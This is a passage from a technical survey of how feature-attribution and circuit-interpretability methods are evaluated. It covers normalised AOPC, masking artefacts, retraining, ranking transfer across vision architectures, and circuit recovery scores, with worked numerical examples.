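Normalisation also removes information a user may want about how few features a model relies on. One feature can explain 70% of f₂'s output, while explaining the same share of f₁'s output takes two. Edin and colleagues agree that relying on few features can be desirable, but recommend measuring it separately with entropy. Treating the weights as shares pᵢ, the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is 1.85 bits for f₁ and 1.16 bits for f₂. Reporting entropy alongside the normalised score separates the spread of a model's evidence from the quality of the explanation.

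Rescaling can also exaggerate trivial mistakes. A linear model with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 has raw score limits of 0.6175 and 0.6325. Reversing the feature ranking lowers the normalised score from 1 to 0, although the features are almost equally important. If all the weights are equal, both limits are 0.625 and the formula divides by zero. The raw limits should therefore appear next to the normalised score.

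### Other ways to rescale

Several recent papers normalise a different part of the calculation. *Tracing the Evidence*, the 2026 study of models that take images and text, rescales each curve to run between the output for the complete input and the output with everything removed. This corrects for differences in confidence. If every output of f₁ were half as large, its raw comprehensiveness would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and rescaling would return it to 0.75. But the outputs of f₁ and f₂ already run from 1 to 0, so rescaling leaves their scores at 0.75 and 0.90. Cai, Ardoin and Wunder's 2025 version of AOPC also adjusts for the confidence of the original prediction.

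Walker and colleagues also rescale the curve and add a penalty. After each step, they compare the share of the output change so far with the share of the total attribution assigned to the features changed so far. For f₁ and f₂ with perfect attributions, these shares are always equal, so the penalty is 0 for both. The final score combines this penalty with the area under the model's curve, which still favours f₂. The penalty alone would compare linear models more fairly, but it also penalises interactions. For example, with Shapley values for f₃, adding x₁ to an empty input restores 70% of the output, while x₁ has only 35% of the attribution.

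Another score is the area between the curves for the two removal orders. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of models that read documents, includes this score along with AOPC, sufficiency and infidelity. With perfect explanations, the area is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 for f₁ and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 for f₂, so this score widens the gap between the models.

### Inputs the model has never seen

All these scores depend on how a model responds to damaged inputs, such as photographs with grey holes or sentences full of mask tokens. A large drop in the output may be caused by the damage itself rather than the missing information.

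Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image network was 76.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged this way reached 63.5%, so the images still contained most of the information needed for the task.

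They proposed retraining the network after removing the features that an attribution method ranks highest, and showed the benefit on artificial data in which only four of the 16 features were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed the same until informative features were removed.

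Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found the usual argument incomplete. Replacing the features certainly caused the change in a given trained model's prediction, but they object that the training data did not determine how the model responds to the replacement. Suppose two classifiers learn the sentiment of single words and both give "excellent" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. Neither saw a mask token in training, and the first gives it a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, perhaps because of their random starting points. Comprehensiveness is then 0.75 for the first and 0.15 for the second, even if they agree on every real word.

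Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include damaged inputs in the original training. For every example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, and made the models much less sensitive to masking. Comprehensiveness scores often fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the best explanations from a random search scored 55.8 points with standard training and 31.6 with the new training. Hase and colleagues warn against concluding that the standard models are easier to explain, since their higher scores may come from erratic responses to masked text.

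The paper by Hase and colleagues is one of the eleven that Edin and colleagues question, but its results also support normalisation. Hase and colleagues estimated the upper limit of each model's score by searching for the best possible explanations. On BoolQ, this estimate fell from 72.8 to 47.8 points with the new training, and LIME's score fell from 52.0 to 36.3. LIME's raw score therefore became worse, but it improved slightly relative to the estimated limit, from 71% to 76%.

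The masked inputs remain unnatural after normalisation. If a model responds erratically to masked text, the search for the limits will exploit those responses, and the scores will still run from 0 to 1. Scores also still depend on what replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all rank a linear model's features optimally when removed features are set to zero. A different replacement can change the best order. For 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), replacing a feature with 0 lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂. If x₂ is instead replaced with its average value of 4, the output falls by only 1, and x₁ should come first.

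For text, Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from the input to standard models. Replacing a word with the mask token or preventing the model from attending to it reduced accuracy the least. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. These options are not available for every architecture. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead. They suspect that placing this token in the middle of a sentence disturbed the model even when the removed word was unimportant, which would weaken comparisons between GPT-2 and the other models.

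Retraining has its own drawbacks. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with large negative scores in place. These features count against the predicted class but can still help identify it, for example when two similar animals share them. A retrained network learns to use them, so its accuracy stays high and a good explanation gets a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

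Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked features instead and retraining only the network's last layer on a small part of the data. This was about 100 times faster than full retraining and left most of the original network unchanged. It also partly answers Hooker and colleagues' objection to their own test, that a retrained network is no longer the one the attribution method explained.

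## Tests of attribution methods across architectures

Most published tests of attribution methods used convolutional networks, while many current image models are transformers. An engineer who picks the best method from an older test needs to know whether it is still the best on a new architecture. A researcher who compares two models with a single attribution method worries that another method would reverse the result.

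The same attribution method can be best on two networks even if the methods rank the networks differently. Suppose method M scores 0.9 on network A and 0.8 on network B, while method N scores 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B. M is the better method on both networks, so the choice of method carries over. But A looks easier to explain than B under M, and harder under N.

### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

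In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. One of the networks, ResNet-50, is convolutional. The other seven cut each photograph into patches and use attention to mix information between them. These seven differ mainly in which patches can exchange information directly.

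Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran on only one of the eight networks, ViT-B/16. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token, an extra vector used to compute the prediction. Of the seven networks with attention, only ViT-B/16, the original design, has such a token. AttnLRP's software has no propagation rules for the newer kinds of attention. The researchers left the other results blank because substituting generic rules would have tested a different method.

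The main test was the pointing game, which counts a success when the highest point of the heat map falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point succeeds about 61% of the time. These are the results for five of the methods:

| Network | How patches mix | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
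| ViT-B/16 | All with all | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Swin-B | Within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| PVT-v2 | With a shrunken copy of the image | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| MaxViT-S | Windows and a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
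| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Grad-CAM has the best or joint-best score of all 13 methods on five networks: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2. It does worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2.

Eleven attribution methods ran on every network. The rankings of these methods had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

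Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cause much of this disagreement. Without them, the same published scores give an average correlation of 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises to 0.87. Users of SmoothGrad or occlusion therefore have more reason to trust older rankings than the figure of 0.35 suggests, and users of class activation maps have less.

### Why Grad-CAM fails with linear attention

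Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps locates the object only if a position in a feature map still corresponds to the same position in the photograph.

Linear attention weakens that link. It saves computation by summarising all patches together instead of comparing every pair, and each position then draws on the summary. Nishankar and colleagues checked that EfficientViT still has a final feature map, a 7 × 7 grid like Swin's. They then measured how much activation strength varied between positions in 20 images. EfficientViT's map was much flatter, with a standard deviation of 0.29 times the mean, compared with 0.56 in Swin.

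Flatness matters because a small unrelated variation can move the peak of a flat feature map. Suppose a map responds to an owl with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 at four positions. If a layer replaces each value with 10% of itself plus 90% of the average, which is 1, the map becomes 1.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Adding an unrelated variation of 0.5 at the last position then raises that value to 1.4 and moves the peak there. The same variation would not have moved the peak in the original map.

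The explanation is plausible but incomplete. ViT-B/16 also lets every patch exchange information with every other, yet Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on it. The two networks with linear attention are two sizes of one design, so another feature of that design could be responsible. Changing only the type of attention within one network would test the explanation more directly.

The occlusion results are evidence against Grad-CAM's finding that EfficientViT relies on the background. On the two EfficientViT networks, the patch whose removal lowered the output most was inside the object's box for 96% and 88% of the images. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM, but an engineer could run it on a few dozen images to check Grad-CAM on an unfamiliar architecture.

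Grad-CAM++ has a different, numerical problem. It weights each position by a fraction whose denominator adds terms that can have opposite signs. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2 − 1.9, the weight is 10. If a tiny change in the image makes the denominator 2 − 2.1, the weight becomes −10. Nishankar and colleagues argue that such cancellation is likely when every patch affects every other and unlikely when attention stays within small windows.

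Their measurements fit this account. They added slight noise to 100 images and recorded the largest relative change in each heat map. On Swin-B, the median change was 0.18 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, where the largest change was 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

### Boxes, outlines and noise

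Some of the results depend more on the test than on the attribution method. A perfect score in the pointing game means only that one pixel fell inside a large, usually central box. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also used exact outlines of the objects and measured what share of each heat map's total fell inside them. The objects fill 18% of the image on average, so a random map scores 0.18.

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51 on Swin-B, 0.60 on MaxViT-S and 0.55 on MobileViT-v2. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM still failed on EfficientViT-B2, scoring 0.27 against VarGrad's 0.57.

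When scored against the outlines, VarGrad came first or tied for first among the four gradient methods on all eight networks, so its rank does carry over between architectures. The test puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because each cell of its 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels and inevitably spills over an object's edges. Both tests also measure agreement with an outline drawn by people, which is not the same as faithfulness.

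The study's direct measure of faithfulness was much less informative. Faithfulness correlation, the score based on removing random sets of features, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and network. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random removals per image, each of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23, so the scores look like chance and are not evidence that the 13 methods are equally faithful or equally unfaithful.

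Stability scores can mislead as well. Attention rollout had the most stable maps on ViT-B/16, but they were nearly flat, and its pointing score of 0.64 was barely above chance. Stability scores also depend on the implementation. In the main experiment, Grad-CAM appeared seven times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with noise changing its maps by an average of 1.94 and 0.27 respectively. The difference disappeared in the repeat on 100 images, which used different code and a different choice of layer and gave averages of 0.27 and 0.32.

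The eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so they differ in size as well as architecture. The main results come from one random seed, and with only eight networks, the statistical test can detect only large gaps between methods. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad did significantly better than plain gradients and gradient × input.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

Klein, Lüth and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They found that rankings of attribution methods mostly carried over between architectures, with class activation maps and LRP as the exceptions. They tested 17 methods with 20 scores on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), using two convolutional networks and one transformer for each kind of data.

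Their faithfulness rankings for images follow the same pattern as in the pointing game. For the 14 methods run on both kinds of network, the rank correlation between convolutional networks and the transformer is 0.72, or 0.85 without the three class activation methods. Among the 14, Grad-CAM fell from third place to joint sixth and Grad-CAM++ from fourth to eleventh. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, came first on both.

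The result for LRP is harder to interpret because Klein and colleagues used different propagation rules for transformers and convolutional networks, so the method changed along with the architecture.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The only image transformer that Klein and colleagues tested uses ordinary attention, so they could not have seen Grad-CAM's failure with linear attention. They also averaged over 11 faithfulness scores and three data sets, which smooths out differences that a single test would show. The individual scores often conflict. For example, a method combining LRP with attention weights ranked first of 17 methods on three of the faithfulness scores and 16th or 17th on three others.

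The kind of data affected faithfulness rankings more than the architecture did. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on photographs but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, which have far fewer dimensions.

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), found much less agreement, even among convolutional networks. They tested eight methods by removing pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy, starting with either the most or the least important pixels. They called two rankings strongly correlated if the rank correlation was above 0.8:

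| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The data set | 5 of 18 |
| Which pixels go first | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is strict, since reversing the order of the top four of eight methods is enough to lower the correlation to 0.76, even if the other four keep their places. Still, some of the changes were large. When the most important pixels were removed first, LRP was the worst method on one ImageNet network but did much better on two others.

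Random error is unlikely to explain these differences, because the test's rankings hardly changed while one network was being trained. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through a set of satellite images. The ranking after 200 passes was almost the same as after 100 or 150, and only slightly different from the one after 50.

Repeatable results can still be biased. A network may respond to blanked-out pixels in its own way throughout training, which would favour the same methods at every stage. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this bias varies from case to case. They tried filling the gaps with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, but none of the rankings they compared became strongly correlated. Their data cannot show whether the rankings differ because different methods suit different networks or because the networks react differently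 to altered pixels.

The method that ranks best on one test can rank worst on another. Gradient × input came first when Duan and colleagues combined all their rankings, but in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game its average rank was 9.5 out of 11, the worst of any method that ran on all eight networks.

### When another method reverses the comparison

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three convolutional networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They first trained only the final layer of each network and then fine-tuned all the layers. For each X-ray, they made one heat map before fine-tuning and one after. The score was the area bright in both maps divided by the area bright in at least one, so a score of 1 means the bright area did not change. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks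 classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when tested with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable when tested with Grad-CAM++. The two methods are similar in that both combine the feature maps of one layer, but Grad-CAM++ gives each map a single weight, while LayerCAM weights every position by its own gradient. Suppose a feature map has activations of 2 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of 0 and 1. With any positive weight, Grad-CAM++ keeps the first position twice as bright as the second. LayerCAM gives values of 0 and 1, so only the second position is bright.

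The reversal is less dramatic than the averages suggest. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, accounts for about 53% of each average. The scores for the separate classes are as follows:

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM: DenseNet, Inception | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | **0.833**, 0.806 | **0.816**, 0.622 |
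| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711, **0.774** | **0.677**, 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617, **0.775** | 0.615, **0.688** |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | **0.825**, 0.720 | **0.818**, 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695, **0.767** | 0.691, **0.725** |

The two methods give different results for which network is more stable only for pneumonia. In each of the other four classes, the same network leads under both methods, but the size of its lead changes enough to reverse the weighted average. In an apparently unweighted comparison, InceptionV3 leads by only 0.019 under LayerCAM, which Elangovan and Ting classify as negligible, while DenseNet201 has a clearer lead of 0.127 under Grad-CAM++.

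It is also debatable whether a stable heat map is a good one. Fine-tuning changed InceptionV3 much more than DenseNet201. It raised InceptionV3's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.767 to 0.965, and DenseNet201's from 0.935 to 0.941. A faithful method might well produce different maps for a network that has changed as much as InceptionV3. LayerCAM's high stability score for InceptionV3 could therefore mean that the network kept using the same regions, or that LayerCAM's maps didn't reflect the change.

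Elangovan and Ting recommend testing any general claim about a model's explanations with at least two methods that work differently. They also want manufacturers of medical AI to name their attribution method when they apply for approval, and to repeat the validation if they change the method. Their evidence covers two related methods, three networks and one task, but a single counterexample shows that a result from one method need not hold for another.

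### The same architecture trained twice

Differences between architectures mean little if two copies of one architecture differ just as much. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons that training randomly switches off. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of two networks it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M,

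consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 when the classifier cannot tell the explanations apart (M = 0.5) and 0 when it always can.

For DenseNet-121 networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the average consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. These scores correspond to classifier accuracies of about 83% and 92%. On handwritten digits, several kinds of neural network scored below 0.1, while support vector machines scored 0.94. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the random seed and the order of the data hardly affect the result.

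The heat maps would look more alike to a person than these figures imply. For example, two networks might give identical attribution scores except in one corner pixel, where the second network's score is always 0.01 higher. The classifier could identify the network every time, so the consistency would be 0, although nobody would notice the difference. Watson and colleagues chose the measure to detect small changes. The earlier correlation of 0.52 between the electrocardiogram maps of retrained networks is easier to interpret.

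Watson and colleagues blame the networks for the inconsistency rather than the attribution methods. They found that the middle layers of retrained networks differed much more than the final layers, and that consistency was only weakly related to two standard measures of explanation quality. Their conclusion is reasonable but unproven, because noise in the attribution methods could add to the inconsistency, as with the electrocardiograms.

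This variation between training runs weakens the comparisons between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues and Klein and colleagues tested one trained copy of each network, and Elangovan and Ting do not report repeated training runs. Some of the apparent effect of architecture could therefore come from the random seed, and training each architecture several times would show how much. The stable rankings that Duan and colleagues found do not rule out a seed effect, because they came from different stages of a single run.

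### Why rankings shift

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proposed a general explanation in 2022, which Elangovan and Ting cite. It builds on the idea, mentioned earlier, that attribution methods fit a simple function g to the model f near the input:

choose g to minimise the average of error(f, g, z) over points z in a neighbourhood of x

Each method fits a linear function g to the model f in a neighbourhood of the input, and the coefficients of g are the attribution scores. For plain gradients, the neighbourhood shrinks to the input itself. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input, occlusion uses copies with one feature missing, and KernelSHAP uses copies with any combination of features missing. If f is linear, the same g fits everywhere and the methods agree, apart from differences such as whether they multiply by the input. If f is nonlinear, the best fit in one neighbourhood can be a poor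 fit in another, so no method is best in every neighbourhood.

Two small models show how this affects both kinds of comparison:

P(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂

Q(x₁, x₂) = 4 × min(2x₁, 1) + 2x₂

In Q, the contribution of x₁ stops growing once x₁ reaches 0.5. At the input (1, 1), with 0 standing for a missing feature, the results are:

| | P: x₁, x₂ | Q: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Occlusion | 3, 2 | 4, 2 |
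| Fall in output when a feature drops by 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 |
| Fall in output when a feature disappears | 3, 2 | 4, 2 |

Occlusion and the gradient do equally well on P. On Q, occlusion scores better when the test removes whole features, and the gradient scores better when the test makes small changes. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how nonlinear the network is between the input and the altered inputs in the test.

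The two methods also rank the models differently by how much they rely on x₁. The gradient gives x₁ a score of 3 in P and 0 in Q, while occlusion gives it 3 in P and 4 in Q. Each method is correct for its own neighbourhood, so averaging their scores would not produce a better answer.

The account does not cover every failure. Class activation maps are not among the eight methods it unifies, and their problems on transformers come from lost positions and unstable fractions. It also cannot explain pointing scores that large boxes raise to 1.00.

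Different attribution methods sometimes lead to the same comparison between models. For example, all eight methods in Edin and colleagues' study did worse on a RoBERTa model than on a BERT model. The methods use different neighbourhoods, so the choice of neighbourhood is unlikely to be the cause. But all eight were scored with the same removal test, and if the RoBERTa model reacts unusually to missing words, that would lower every score.

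## Explaining the function or explaining the mechanism

Implementation invariance requires networks with equal outputs to get equal attributions. But two networks can reach the same outputs through different computations, and an explanation that has to be identical for both cannot show how they differ.

The function |x|, which removes a number's sign, is a small example. Here are two networks that compute it:

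sum network: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

difference network: 2·ReLU(x) − x

The sum network has one unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The difference network doubles positive inputs and then subtracts the input. At x = 3 with a baseline of 0, every complete attribution method gives the input a score of 3 in both networks, because x is the only feature and the output rises from 0 to 3. The parts inside contribute different amounts:

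| | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the input at x = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contributions of the two parts at x = 3 | 3, 0 | 6, −3 |
| Contributions of the two parts at x = −3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Output at x = 3 without the second part | 3 | 6 |

Someone who only runs the networks can ignore the lower rows, because the two networks give the same output for every input. But those rows matter to an engineer who wants to shrink the networks. If all the inputs are positive, deleting the second part does no harm in the sum network but doubles the output of the difference network.

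### Do equal predictions mean equal reasoning?

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is hard to dispute that equal reasoning implies equal predictions, since a network without randomness that repeats the same steps will get the same result. The converse, that equal predictions imply equal reasoning, is false for the two |x| networks if "reasoning" means the steps of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to show which tests depend on the assumption, and did not defend it. They derived two consequences from it that researchers use.

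The first is the rule against explaining two models differently when they make the same predictions. In 2019 Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different explanations, which counts against the explanation method under this rule. But the imitator may work differently from the original, and then its explanation should differ too. If someone trained the difference network to imitate the sum network, the contributions of the parts would change from (3, 0) to (6, −3), and both descriptions would be accurate.

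The second consequence is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Some explanations, such as decision trees and lists of rules, can make decisions themselves, and testers count how often these match the model's. For other explanations, people see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's decision. A long table of inputs and answers would score perfectly on the first test without using any of the network's steps. A high score is good evidence that an explanation describes the decisions on the tested inputs, but little evidence about how the network reached them.

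### Behaviour or process

Many researchers want only a description of a model's behaviour. For example, Shanklin and colleagues' scheme for faithfulness scores covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs. This suits the rejected loan applicants in their case study, because an applicant who asks which change would reverse the decision should get the same answer for any two networks with equal outputs.

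Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, judged an explanation by whether the understanding it gives a person fits the system's behaviour in further cases. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not necessary. In their example, a self-driving car crashes after misreading a 20 km/h sign as 50 because debris covered its camera. A person who hears this will expect the car to read the sign correctly with a clean camera. If it doesn't, the person has to revise their understanding and test it again. They leave it to society and regulators to decide how much testing is enough.

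Other researchers want to explain the model's internal process. They hope to learn how a model solves a whole class of problems, and so how it will handle new ones. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) similarly distinguishes finding influential input features from interpreting the reasoning inside the model.

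For networks that are equivalent on every input, this hope adds nothing, because they will handle new problems identically too. The process matters when people have checked the outputs on only some inputs, or when they intend to change the network. Both situations arise in this example, with three features that are normally 0 or 1:

two-step network: h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then y = ReLU(h + x₃ − 1)

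one-step explanation: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

The network and the explanation both give 1 when all three features are 1, and 0 for the other seven combinations of 0s and 1s. At the unusual input (0, 0, 2), the network gives 1 and the explanation gives 0. If an engineer sets h to 0 at the input (1, 1, 1), the network's output falls from 1 to 0. The explanation cannot predict this change because it does not contain h.

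Errors like this can occur in tools for studying language models. A transcoder is trained to replace part of a network, reproducing its output with units that are easier to interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that transcoders spanning several layers can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The transcoder then matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model produces it. The evidence comes from a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew.

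An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpreting transformers, describes a similar failure with the absolute value function. It also suggests that the damage may be limited, because a transcoder that replaces one step at a time has to match the network's internal state after each step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every operation are probably the same program, even though many different programs produce the same sorted list.

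### Attributing behaviour to parts of a language model

Researchers most often study the process in language models by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on one task. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's vector separately. Each node adds its output to a running total that all later nodes can read, so the graph has an edge from each node to every later one.

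Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2025 comparison that the techniques for scoring parts of a network are largely the same as those for scoring input features. Replacing a node's output and observing the result corresponds to occlusion, and Shapley values and gradient methods also have versions for network parts. The difference is that the score goes to a head or a neuron instead of a word.

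The best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually test the circuit by keeping it intact, ablating everything else, and checking whether the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". Ablating a part means replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many sentences, or its output for a different sentence.

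### The recovery score

The raw preference for "Mary" would be hard to compare between models, since some have much larger logits than others. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, therefore use the recovery score

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of two answers, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it reaches the full model's logit difference. Here are two invented models:

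| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ablated, m(∅) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Full model, m(M) | 4.5 | 11 |
| Circuit only, m(C) | 3.5 | 8 |
| Recovery score | 3/4 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same number leaves the score unchanged, which removes the difference in scale.

The score can go above 1 or below 0. Suppose model 1 has three components that add 3, 2 and −1 to the baseline logit difference of 0.5. A circuit with only the first component gives 3.5, as in the table. A circuit with the first two gives 5.5 and scores 5/4 = 1.25, because it leaves out the component that counts against the right answer. Its score therefore overstates how well it describes the model. A circuit with only the third component gives −0.5 and scores −0.25.

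Unlike normalised AOPC, the recovery score is not scaled to the best and worst possible results, which Mueller and colleagues note are hard to anticipate for a realistic network. A score of 0.75 may therefore be close to the best that a circuit of a given size can do in one model and far from the best in another.

### The method of ablation changes the score

The two |x| networks show how much the score depends on the ablation. Take the first part of each network as the circuit, let m be the output at x = 3, and replace the second part's value with its value at some other input:

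| Replacement values from | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 (the same as zeros) | 3/3 = 1 | 6/3 = 2 |
| x = −1 | (4 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1.5 | (7 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 3 |
| x = −3 | undefined | undefined |

The last row has no result because both networks also output 3 at x = −3, so the score divides by zero. The columns differ in the first two rows even though the networks compute the same function, so recovery scores lack implementation invariance.

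Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same sensitivity in practice. They listed six choices a tester has to make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values to use and whether to ablate at every word. The seven earlier studies they examined each used a different combination.

Wang and colleagues reported that the GPT-2 circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated nodes by replacing their values with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the typical score rose well above 100%. Scores were generally lower when they used values from other sentences instead of averages, or ablated at every word instead of at specific words. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues find the scores above 100% worrying because ablating edges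 at specific words best matches what the original study proposed.

The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for some real sentences. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

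They think the ablation partly defines the task, so they do not conclude that one method of ablation is right. Replacing a component's values with zeros removes everything it provides, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing them with values from similar sentences keeps that information, which those sentences share, and tests only how the model chooses between names.

They confirmed this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from compiling a known program rather than from training. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input of a given length. The edge is essential if ablation replaces its values with zeros, but not if it replaces them with values from another input. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and then penalized search methods for missing it. Once Miller and colleagues used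 the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to run the search, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice can mislead in a trained model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (November 2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These values hardly varied between questions, so the model depended on the signal but got no information from it about a particular capital. The usual check, a comparison with random neurons, does not detect this.

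### A benchmark with fixed choices

Mueller and colleagues made scores more comparable by giving each test input a fixed replacement input, which all methods use for ablation. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they calculate the recovery score at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarise the resulting curve by the area under it, where more is better, and by the area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance, where 0 is best.

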